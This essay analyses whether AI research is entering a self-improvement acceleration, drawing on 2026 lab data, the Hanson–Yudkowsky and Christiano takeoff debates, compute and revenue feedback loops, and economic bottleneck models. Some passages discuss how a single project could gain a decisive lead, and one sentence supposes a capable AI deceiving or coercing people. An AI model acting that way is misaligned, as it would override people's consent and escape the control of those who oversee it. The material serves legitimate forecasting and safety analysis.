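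The industry's best score is also a poor guide to any one company's progress, because the leader changes. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes the same effect in revenue. The leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Growth in the total sped up because Anthropic had become a larger part of it, and would have done so even if both companies had kept growing at the same rates as before.

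Recent scores on the public index don't settle whether AI progress has accelerated. Epoch AI's newsletter reported that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on 9 November 2026, five points above GPT-6 Astra and above the earlier trend, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a week later. The record had been rising by about 14 points a year, so five points is a little over four months of ordinary progress. One good month can lift the record above its trend without changing the long-term rate of improvement.

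### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Two weeks later OpenAI released a measure with a far sharper bend. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, after pretraining and before reinforcement learning. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 3 is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it had to choose among three equally likely options. Pachocki wants AI companies to adopt shared limits on this measure, and said that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify showing competitors where OpenAI stood (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

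*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to compute and data, would have predicted a slowdown.

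A sevenfold change is too large to dismiss as noise, but it needn't have come from AI labour. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on LessWrong, offers another explanation. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Then, in about March 2026, it finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied two years of ordinary human research in one go, and then used chips that it had been unable to exploit before. The five or six months between Spud and the next big model are enough time for a large training run. gw doesn't insist that this is what happened, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation. If this is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog of research.

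Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but score 127 and 149 on the capability index. That 22-point difference equals more than a year and a half of progress at the recent rate, and most of it came from reinforcement learning. In 2026, OpenAI's loss broke its trend, but its scores on the index did not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's researchers hypothesized on 5 December that this happened because models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning.

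Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded by publishing the company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool because it lets developers forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Anthropic worries that a limit on loss would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning instead. Using loss to measure an intelligence explosion has a similar problem, because a sevenfold change in the rate at which loss falls doesn't mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast, and no one knows how to convert one into the other.

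### Google's steady pace and Naam's doubts

Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in the same October 2026 report that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, even though AI wrote most of its code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and more investment in its organisation. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported.

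Those two statements could both be true, although they sound contradictory and the second was perhaps a little promotional. In the Jones model, a fixed staff makes slower and slower progress as ideas get harder to find. A company may therefore need more and more help from AI just to keep its progress steady. Ramez Naam includes this point in his case against an explosion. He thinks companies already need exponentially more resources to maintain the pace, and that better AI may soon be one of those resources.

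Naam expects AI to keep improving incredibly fast by the standards of almost any other technology, but he disputes that the improvement will run away. He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, and that impressive figures, such as the share of code written by AI, translate into much smaller gains in research progress. His central estimate is that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself.

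That is much more pessimistic than the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, who used the fourfold self-report and found that the loop had a little over half the strength needed to reach the 15% threshold. With their other values unchanged, Naam's range would mean Claude had made Anthropic's staff only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over the same period. So the dispute is largely about the productivity figure that Greenblatt wanted someone to measure properly.

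Part of Naam's case is already out of date. He wrote in September that he saw no signs of acceleration, which was a fair reading of the public data at the time. METR's figures from inside Anthropic appeared six weeks later, followed by OpenAI's loss data. These don't refute his main claim. The pace of progress could double because companies add more chips, more staff and better AI all at once, even if the loop on its own is too weak to keep going. Naam asks for better data and acknowledges that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

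### More compute, more staff or AI labour

METR's confidence about training compute rules out less than it seems to, because researchers use a separate and larger part of the compute budget to try out ideas. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more chips for experiments. After accounting for this, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI labour.

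He uses a formula of Greenblatt's in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

where labour includes both people and AI. Software has recently supplied a little under half of overall progress (threefold a year out of tenfold), and the growth of training compute has supplied the rest. With those figures, the formula gives the following speed-ups in overall progress, if training compute keeps to its old trend. All the increases are relative to where the old trend would have put them.

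| Rise in research labour | Research compute on its old trend | Research compute raised by the same factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 4-fold | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 8-fold | 2.0 | 4.3 |

METR's estimated 1.9-fold speed-up would take nearly seven times as much labour if research compute had stayed on trend, but only about three times as much if compute had risen in step. Staff reported a fourfold increase, which lies between the two. The survey and METR's estimate could therefore both be roughly right if Anthropic also raised its research compute above trend. If it didn't, either the staff underestimated what Claude does for them, which few people believe, or something else, such as a new training method, caused part of the speed-up.

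The exponents are guesses, and estimates of how well labour can replace compute range from very well to hardly at all. Even if we knew the exponents exactly, we couldn't attribute a single percentage of the speedup to AI, because the table shows that a fourfold rise in labour adds 0.5 to the pace by itself and also makes extra compute far more valuable. Whether AI should get credit for that extra value depends on the question. An explanation of why Anthropic is moving faster might reasonably include it, since the company would have had less use for the chips without AI. But a software intelligence explosion assumes a fixed stock of chips, so for that question the extra value doesn't count and only the middle column applies.

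Staff growth could explain the acceleration only if Anthropic had been hiring faster than before, since the old pace already included steady growth. METR saw Anthropic's staff numbers and guessed that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, which leaves about a fifth for staff, compute and everything else combined. Anthropic could let others check this by publishing how its headcount and research compute grew before and after October 2025.

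Later models will help distinguish between some of the remaining explanations. A better model helps only with research done after it arrives, and the results take months to reach new models. If AI labour is the main cause, the models of 2027, built on a full year of work with Mythos and its successors, should improve faster than those of 2026. If Anthropic has merely caught up on reasoning and OpenAI on pretraining, their progress should stay at its present speed or slow down.

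## Growth inside one project or across the whole economy

AI research may not speed up equally everywhere. METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, while Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up from AI. If a difference like that lasted and grew, one company could leave the others far behind. Good's argument leaves open whether a machine that designs better machines would belong to a project that keeps every improvement to itself, or would be one of thousands whose owners copy, buy and sell improvements, so that the whole economy speeds up together.

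Hanson thought the biggest disagreement in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky was whether growth would happen inside one project or across the whole economy. Yudkowsky expected that a single AI could pull far ahead by improving itself. As Hanson understood him, this might take only a few weeks, starting from a system too weak for anyone to notice. Hanson expected many small innovations from many competitors. He wasn't predicting slow growth, though, and Yudkowsky took him to mean an economy that doubles every month.

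### Toolmakers and brains

Hanson asked readers to imagine they were considering an investment in UberTool, a company that makes tools for making tools. The company uses each improved version to build the next, sells almost nothing in the meantime, and plans to emerge with costs so low that it can take over most industries. Hanson pointed out that groups of tools often improve one another for a while, but the gains usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three such bursts in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

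Hanson's real-world example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could help a team build better computer tools, which would then help it build even better ones. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had seen further ahead than almost anyone, but his tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

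Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop left out the most important part, the brains that designed the tools, which stayed the same as the tools got better. He thought the same was true of nearly all history. Natural selection has produced ever more complicated animals while itself changing only a few times, for instance when sex evolved. People have accumulated science with the same kind of brain the first farmers had. An AI that could redesign itself would improve the inventor as well as the inventions, so Yudkowsky saw no reason for its progress to follow past growth rates.

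His main precedent was the human brain. It is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's and has mostly the same areas, but four chimpanzees can't do the work of one person. He also responded to the worry that each gain in intelligence might take exponentially more effort than the last. Natural selection put roughly constant pressure on our ancestors, and they didn't seem to need exponentially more time for each improvement. That is some evidence against steeply diminishing returns up to human intelligence, but it doesn't show what happens beyond that level.

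Hanson tested the theory against economic history. If changes to the inventor matter most, growth should have jumped far more when humans first appeared than when farming or industry began, but he found the three jumps similar in size. He also could not see how writing, which Yudkowsky considered one of the changes that matter most, could have caused farming. Few people could write, and what they wrote did little to help grow crops. Yudkowsky thought Hanson was reading too much into the theory. He added that farming had improved the inventor in a sense, because it fed many more people who could invent things.

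Hanson had the stronger argument in this exchange, because a theory that can count farming as either kind of change is little help in predicting when growth will speed up. But his own evidence consists of three transitions, and in none of them did the new technology do research by itself.

### Cities, cars and copied ideas

The two also disagreed about what makes a mind powerful. Hanson compared minds to New York, whose streets and subways have many design faults. Somebody could build a better planned city, but few people would move there, because most of New York's value lies in what has accumulated in it. He thought a mind's power likewise comes mostly from the many things it knows, and that AI would improve gradually as developers added more. Yudkowsky thought a mind was more like a car, a single machine whose parts have to work together. In his example, someone who dials 90% of his phone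 number correctly still doesn't reach him.

Hanson expected AI to develop as the car industry had. The first carmakers each built what they liked, but suppliers, filling stations and repair shops then grew up around shared standards, and anyone who ignored the standards lost the benefit of everyone else's improvements. Yudkowsky doubted that AI systems could share much. Two systems that saw an apple for the first time would each form their own internal concept of it, and he thought a system would usually find it easier to learn something from scratch than to translate what another had learned.

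Later research has given both Yudkowsky and Hanson some support. Most of the algorithmic progress that Gundlach and colleagues could explain came from the transformer and the Chinchilla recipe, which fits Yudkowsky's picture of a few deep insights. According to the experiment on Patel's website, better data had saved more compute than better training recipes, at least in small models, which fits Hanson's emphasis on content.

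Hanson was closer to the truth about sharing. Companies published the transformer and Chinchilla, and their rivals used them. Distillation lets one model learn from another even if the two don't share internal concepts. But companies could start to share less. Anthropic had METR withhold details of its research partly because they might help competitors.

Hanson also considered what Yudkowsky's picture would require. If a system found twenty insights in a row, and each doubled its power just enough to let it find the next, its power would grow about a millionfold. Hanson saw no evidence that AI research contained such a dense series of insights, and doubted that even a millionfold gain would let one AI take over the world. A gain that large no longer seems far-fetched. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, it doubles twenty times in less than thirteen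 years. But that progress came from many insights, large and small, and from thousands of people at competing organisations.

Hanson has remained unconvinced. In *Robin Hanson & Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk* (Liron, 2024), he still put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1%, while Shapira put it at around 50%.

### A slightly worse machine comes first

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives a different argument against a sudden leap. He reasons that a slightly worse version of a machine is easier to build than the machine itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. If a very powerful AI would transform the economy, one that was nearly as good would transform it nearly as much. By the time the more powerful system arrived, weaker ones would already have sped up the world economy, and the new system's owner would face rivals who also had strong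 AI.

This "slow takeoff" would be slow only compared with Yudkowsky's. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano's test is whether world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. At 3%, which is closer to the usual rate, doubling takes more than 23 years.

The weak point is the assumption that a slightly worse AI would be only slightly less useful. If an AI could do every part of a research project except choose the question, the project would still have to wait for a person, so the last improvement might matter far more than earlier ones. Chimpanzees seem to be an example, since they are closely related to us but have no technology. But evolution never selected them for engineering, whereas AI companies try to make every model useful and sell it as soon as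 it is.

So far, events have followed the order Christiano predicted. AI was writing most of Anthropic's code, and AI companies' revenue was growing several-fold a year, before any system could run AI research alone. Yudkowsky has since acknowledged that deep learning advanced and generalised earlier than he had described to Hanson. In that later exchange, he firmly predicted only that an explosion would follow once AI was well above John von Neumann's level. But world output is growing far more slowly than 19% a year, so a sudden leap could still come before the slow takeoff Christiano expected.

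### Three loops and their owners

Yudkowsky accepted that a lone project improving only its software would still have to buy chips and electricity from others, and that its discoveries could speed up only part of its work. He thought molecular nanotechnology, a hypothetical way of building things atom by atom, might one day let a project make everything it needed. Without such a technology, how far one project could pull ahead depends on how much it could achieve with software alone.

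Davidson and colleagues distinguish three loops on this basis. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms and data. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips; TSMC, which makes them; and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. In the chip production loop, robots mine the materials and build and run the factories.

They expect AI to take over software first because AI companies can watch their own researchers at work and generate the data needed to automate their work. Chip research happens largely at other companies, where experienced staff pass much of the knowledge on to apprentices, and its experiments need physical equipment. Chip production also needs advanced robots, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI.

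The loops' effects add up, because AI would keep improving software while it designed and built chips. The table gives Davidson and colleagues' rough estimates for the loops combined. These estimates again ignore obstacles such as regulation.

| What AI has taken over | Longest wait in a round | Chance that progress keeps accelerating | Possible gain in effective compute | Who would control it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
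| Software research | months, to train a model | about 50% | 10¹²-fold | owners of existing chips and the best algorithms, mostly in the US |
| Software and chip research | many months, to produce the new chips | about 75% | 10¹⁸-fold | also chip companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
| Both, and chip production | years, to build factories | about 90% | 10²³-fold | also builders, mines and energy companies, including in China and the Gulf states |

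They count a thousandfold gain in effective compute as a jump the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If that relationship held, software alone could provide about four such jumps, better chips two more, and making more chips about another two. Collecting all of the sun's energy in space could add three more.

Yudkowsky's picture fits the software loop best. One company could run that loop inside its own data centres, and if the explosion went far enough, a small lead might become a huge one. Hanson's picture fits the full set of loops, where progress would depend on thousands of suppliers in many countries, any of which could also sell to a rival. Who is right may therefore depend on how much software improves before the software loop slows. In the fastest scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, software improves at least a millionfold within months and AI then finds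 ways to build chips much sooner, so the loops that would otherwise be slower are already fast when they start.

### When AI pays for its own chips

A better model also earns more money, which its developer can spend on chips and data for the next one. This loop can run even if AI does no research. Cunningham and colleagues point out that it can run through one company's revenue as well as through the whole economy. A single company can usually buy more chips without raising their price much, and the researchers consider it self-evident that AI companies are already doing this.

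Two feedback loops that would each fade alone can keep accelerating together. Suppose that, with a fixed stock of chips, a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency makes efficiency improve 0.8% faster. That is less than the 1% needed to keep growth exponential, so the loop fades. Suppose also that, with fixed efficiency, 1% more chips earn the company enough money to add chips 0.8% faster, so this loop fades too.

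Now suppose each loop helps the other. With 1% more chips, the company can run more experiments, which makes efficiency improve 0.4% faster. A 1% rise in efficiency makes the company's AI more valuable, which lets it add chips 0.4% faster. If efficiency and chips both rise by 1%, each grows 1.2% faster, which is more than enough. The table shows successive doubling times for efficiency, in months. In the last column, efficiency and chips start growing at the same rate.

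| Doubling of efficiency | Fixed stock of chips | Both loops together |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 | 10.4 |
| Second | 13.8 | 9.1 |
| Third | 15.8 | 7.9 |
| Fourth | 18.2 | 6.9 |
| Fifth | 20.9 | 6.0 |
| All five | 80.7 | 40.4 |

The outcome depends on the links between the loops. Each loop falls short of the threshold by 0.2, so the product of the two shortfalls is 0.04. Each link has a strength of 0.4, and growth accelerates because the product of the two strengths, 0.16, is more than 0.04. If customers wouldn't pay more for better AI, one link would be zero, making the product zero, and growth would eventually fade however much the extra chips helped research.

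For AI companies, Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition with three terms, which must add up to more than 1. One is the loop in which AI improves its own algorithms. The others are the loops in which AI earns money for training compute and data, and for the compute that research uses. They haven't estimated the whole sum, but a rough attempt shows how much the money might matter:

- **AI's help with research** contributes about 0.6, if each point on the Epoch index makes researchers 9% more productive.
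- **Money for training** contributes about 0.5. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year while the best index score rose by 14 points a year, or about 8% a point. Doubling training compute adds 4.5 points, which at that rate brings in about 40% more revenue, roughly half a doubling.
- **Money for research compute** contributes about 0.3, if compute has a weight of two thirds in research, as Ho and Whitfill guessed.

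The loops' combined strength is about 1.4, which would already be enough for growth to accelerate, although no loop is strong enough alone. Without AI's help with research, the total is a little under 0.9. The acceleration would not be a software intelligence explosion, because it needs a growing supply of chips.

The total is also probably too high. It is based on attributing all the growth in revenue to better models, but some of that growth came from customers who had only just discovered what AI could already do. If better models caused half of the growth, and AI has made researchers twice as productive instead of four times, the total falls to about 0.7. Nobody yet knows whether the true figure is above or below 1, but a test of the software loop alone could miss an acceleration that depends on money.

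In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to a network of research fields, where progress in one makes research in the others more productive. Growth becomes explosive if these links and the reinvested money together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on recent trends, growth reaches infinity within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other fields. The 5% is modest, but full automation of software research is a large assumption. They find that bottlenecks don't change the result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough, but a sceptic would doubt that it will.

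### Rivals and building sites in 2026

Hanson wrote in 2008 that one competitor is more likely to pull far ahead of the rest if winning once makes it easier to win again, or if a few design choices matter far more than the others. A large lead is less likely if information leaks, if competitors share standards, or if they need supplies from one another. Hanson thought leaks explained much of the difference between past cases. The first successful form of life seems to have wiped out every other form, whereas farming and industry spread among many competitors, who could copy one another.

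The leading AI companies look like competitors of the second kind. Claude Fable 5.2's lead on the Epoch index in November 2026 lasted about a week, and GPT-5 and Grok 4 were also close in 2025. No company has yet turned a better model into a lasting public lead. But scores for released models can't show how far ahead a company is in private, and a company whose best model speeds up its own research has a reason to delay its release.

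A close race could also end with one company far ahead. Yudkowsky argued that races become less stable as AI does more of its own improvement. In his example, one country is the first to run simulated human researchers at a thousand times human speed, so a one-day lead gives it nearly three years of research. He also noted that the United States was briefly the only country with nuclear weapons, which gave it a decisive military advantage.

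Open models, which anyone can download and run, are a large leak in Hanson's sense. Meta, OpenAI and Chinese companies have released them. How much they limit a leader's advantage depends on how many months they trail and how fast the leader is progressing. An open model six months behind would be about 7 points behind on the index at the recent pace, but 70 points behind if the leader moved ten times as fast. Followers could keep the gap small only if they sped up too, perhaps by using the open models in their own research.

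The wider loops also need money, electricity and places to build. According to Cunningham and colleagues, AI companies fund most of their spending with outside investment, not revenue. Investors can therefore let companies expand before AI has earned the money, but they can also stop the expansion while the models are still improving. Spending can't keep growing at its recent rate for long. If OpenAI's compute budget of about $50 billion for 2026 tripled every year, it would pass $36 trillion in 2032, more than the American economy now produces in a year. Long before that, spending growth would have to slow or AI would have to make the economy much larger.

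Cunningham and colleagues cite figures from The Economist that local opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that developers have cancelled $85 billion worth of projects in three years. Opposition had not yet stopped the overall expansion, since the world's stock of AI chips was still growing about 3.3-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues think that shortages of power or capital may slow this growth later.

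If such limits stopped the growth in chips, they would weaken the software loop less than the loops that involve many companies and countries. Companies would still have the chips they already owned, and whichever had the most chips and the best algorithms could run the software loop fastest. Blocking new data centres might therefore make an explosion less likely, but make any explosion that did happen more likely to happen inside a single company.

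## Whether more intelligence would grant the other wishes

The second claim in the wish comparison is that a general AI could do almost anything for people. How far that is true depends on why people don't already have what they want, and a lack of intelligence is only one of the reasons.

### What stands in the way

Some wishes need only reasoning. Someone who wants a proof, a computer program or a winning chess move usually has all the relevant facts and lacks only the right sequence of steps. More intelligence directly helps to find those steps, as do faster thinking and more copies of the AI.

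Other wishes depend on facts nobody has yet. If no existing data bear on whether a new drug harms one patient in ten thousand, thought alone cannot settle the question. A more intelligent researcher can still design a better trial, learn more from old data or replace some tests with simulations. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, produced in one year what laboratory methods would have needed 80 years to produce. But DeepMind trained AlphaFold on shapes laboratories had already measured, and it mainly predicts a protein's final shape, which leaves much about the protein's behaviour unknown.

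Physical work is a third obstacle, because intelligence can design a house but someone or something still has to build it. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) presents an economic model in which people keep working, even with unlimited compute, as long as there is at least one essential physical task that machines can't do. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots to remove most of this obstacle. They compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots in 2025 to that of an extremely drunk person, but they think robots mainly need better control, which is a problem for AI to solve, and cheaper production. The price of solar panels has fallen by about a fifth with every doubling of the total ever installed. If robot prices followed the same curve, making 100,000 times as many robots would cut their price by about 97.5%.

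Many wishes also need other people's consent. An intelligent adviser might find a deal that suits more of the people involved, but they still need time to consider it, and they may refuse. Institutions' schedules can also cause delays. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine, where almost a month passed between the announcement of the trial results and a key meeting of the American drug regulator's advisers, possibly because the regulator must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. A very capable system could deceive or coerce people, but then it wouldn't have their consent.

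Finally, some wishes are impossible, or close to it. Two candidates can't both win the same election. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors of measurement grow exponentially. If they double every two days, measuring a thousand times as precisely extends the forecast by only about 20 days. In some computing problems, the work doubles with every item added, so a trillion times as much computing power can handle only about 40 more items. A more intelligent system might find a method that avoids this doubling, or an approximate answer that is good enough, so it's often hard to know in advance whether a wish can be granted.

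Most wishes people care about face several of these obstacles at once. A cure for Alzheimer's disease needs an idea for a treatment, experiments to test it, factories to make it, and regulators and patients willing to accept it. If an AI came up with the idea in an afternoon, the other requirements would remain.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI research faces fewer of these obstacles than most work, because its experiments run on computers and are often easy to score. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, the skills needed to improve AI algorithms, from broad capabilities, the skills that matter across the economy. The self-improvement loop requires only narrow capabilities, so AI research could accelerate even if most other work did not.

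The condition for broad capabilities has an extra term, which measures whether gains in algorithmic efficiency become less useful for other work as they accumulate. Suppose a 1% rise in efficiency makes efficiency improve 1.2% faster, which is above the threshold of 1, but weakens the effect of further efficiency gains on broad capabilities by 0.3%. The total for broad capabilities is then 1.2 minus 0.3, or 0.9, which is below the threshold. By the time efficiency has risen a thousandfold, its percentage growth rate is four times what it was at the start, while the percentage growth rate of broad capabilities has halved.

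AI could accelerate only in narrow capabilities if it became better than people at optimising algorithms but had too little data to learn, say, how to run a hospital. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than a general acceleration. They admit that dividing narrow from general capabilities is a strong simplification, because skills that are easy to check include much of mathematics and programming, which are useful well beyond AI research.

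Narrow progress could also lead to broad progress. An automated AI researcher trying to raise its benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while people use it. A system with that algorithm could learn the hospital manager's job much as a person does. Nobody knows how likely such a discovery is, but it would remove the main reason to expect narrow and broad capabilities to diverge.

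### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up technology in general. They argue that once AI systems together do as much research as all human researchers, a century of technological progress would probably follow within about ten years. To illustrate this, they imagine the century after 1925 happening ten times as fast. The first moon landing would come in 1929, less than four years after the first nonstop flight across the Pacific, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours.

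Their arithmetic uses the Jones equation for the whole economy, with λ = 0.75 for crowding and β = 2.4 for how quickly ideas get harder to find. If research effort grows by 4% a year, roughly its past rate, technology improves by 0.75/2.4 × 4%, or 1.25% a year. Over a century that makes the economy about three and a half times as productive. Getting there in ten years takes the following increase in research effort:

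1. Technology has to improve ten times as fast. Because extra researchers get in one another's way, this takes 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5 times, as much effort from the start.
2. Ideas then get harder to find ten times as fast, so effort must grow by 40% a year instead of 4%. Over a decade that is another 29-fold.
3. Multiplying the two gives a little over 600-fold.

If effort grows smoothly instead of jumping at the start, they calculate that it has to double about every year, or grow a thousandfold over the decade. They then allow for laboratories and physical work. If thinking has a weight of 0.7 in research, and the physical part has a weight of 0.3 and doesn't grow, the required increase is about ten times larger, or 10,000-fold.

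On the supply side, they estimate that AI's research effort is growing about 25-fold a year, because models run about ten times as efficiently each year on 2.5 times as many chips. Their conservative scenario assumes that this slows to fivefold a year once AI has caught up with human researchers. Over ten years that is still about ten million times as much effort, a thousand times more than they need. (A later passage gives ten billion, which doesn't match their own table.)

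The conservative scenario leaves out the self-improvement loop, so it doesn't depend on the first claim in the wish image. Ordinary growth in chips and efficiency would supply enough researchers.

The argument is weakest where it treats thinking as a substitute for experiments. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, enough thought can make up for any shortage of laboratories. In defense of this, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the most informative experiments, and that people would have strong incentives to build more laboratories and eventually automate them.

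In a footnote they consider a less favourable case, suggested by the economist Phil Trammell. In this case, more and more of the remaining research is waiting for experiments that must be done in sequence, so the pace of progress rises only with the logarithm of effort. Ten million times the effort then makes progress about 13 times as fast. Since effort reaches that level only at the end of the decade, the average pace is about seven times the old one, which gives 70 years of progress in ten. This estimate doesn't allow for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that their conclusion is no longer clear in this case.

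### The slowest necessary part

Economists have a more general version of this objection. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) treats the economy as a set of tasks that are all necessary, so output depends heavily on the "weak links", the tasks that people and machines do worst. These tasks limit the whole economy in the same way that one slow part limits a research project.

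They ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some share w of the economy while nothing else changed. Output would be multiplied by

(1/(1−w))^(s/(1−s))

where s is again the elasticity of substitution, this time between tasks. The table shows the results for three values of s. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3.

| Work at which machines become infinitely productive | s = 0.3 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.75 |
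|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work (a third of GDP) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| All but 5% of GDP | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

With their value of s, machines that could do unlimited amounts of all cognitive work would enlarge the economy by less than a fifth. With s at 0.75, the same machines would more than triple it, and with s at 1, every entry in the table would be infinite. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on s, which economists can estimate only from past technologies.

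Past technologies support the economists. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones's observation that the computer on an ordinary desk is now about 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s. Yet American income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year, its average since 1870.

But computers took over only certain tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87% of the growth in American business productivity between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if machines had done only the tasks they already did in 1950. Most of the gain came from machines taking over more tasks, so it matters a great deal whether AI is general.

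The table also leaves out research. A million tireless engineers might find a way to build houses with half the labour, which would strengthen a weak link. Jones and Tonetti include this in a second model, where automation produces ideas and ideas lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines improve throughout the economy as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. The model then produces an explosion, with income becoming infinite by about 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people.

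Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces the disagreement largely to how seriously each side takes such bottlenecks. The two sides also partly measure different things. MacAskill and Moorhouse say overall progress is an average across fields, so great advances in mathematics and computer science could make up for a lack of progress in medicine. That makes sense for a list of separate wishes, but the weak-link model fits better for a single wish that needs every step, such as the cure for Alzheimer's.

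GDP can also understate progress. Farming became so productive that it now makes up less than 1% of the American economy, although people still need to eat. If AI gave people decades of extra healthy life, the benefit could far exceed any change in GDP.

Weak links don't offer the same protection against harm. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that someone who wants to do damage needs to break only one. A system that was superhuman at programming but ordinary at everything else could help a criminal hack a bank, even though it couldn't run one.

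### A proof that computers could check in a day

The events of 2026 show which kinds of wish come true first, but they can't confirm or refute a prediction about the decade after AI matches the world's researchers, because that hasn't happened yet.

The clearest success needed only reasoning, with no laboratory to build or patients to recruit. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people had compiled the code within a day, and several independent checking programs had accepted the proof.

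Understanding the proof is taking longer. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge published no readable version because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide to the argument, written with the help of AI models. Its 22 November draft still relied on thirteen hypotheses that the guide itself didn't prove. Mathematicians now have an answer to whether the conjecture is true, but they will probably have to wait to understand why.

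Cunningham and colleagues described much the same pattern two months earlier, when they suggested that AI might solve long-standing puzzles in mathematics while progress in messier fields stayed slow. The pattern also fits MacAskill and Moorhouse's expectation that mathematics would be among the fields that speed up most.

### Laboratories, paid work and GDP

Progress in biology has been less smooth. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists adapted for editing genes. The search took about 20,000 hours in total, or ten years of full-time work for one person. In early October the system's function was still unknown. The agents could search existing data, but learning what the enzymes do in a cell takes experiments.

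How much the agents achieved by themselves is also in dispute. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a former doctoral researcher in Copenhagen, who called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested, though he didn't allege deliberate copying. Anthropic says that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them.

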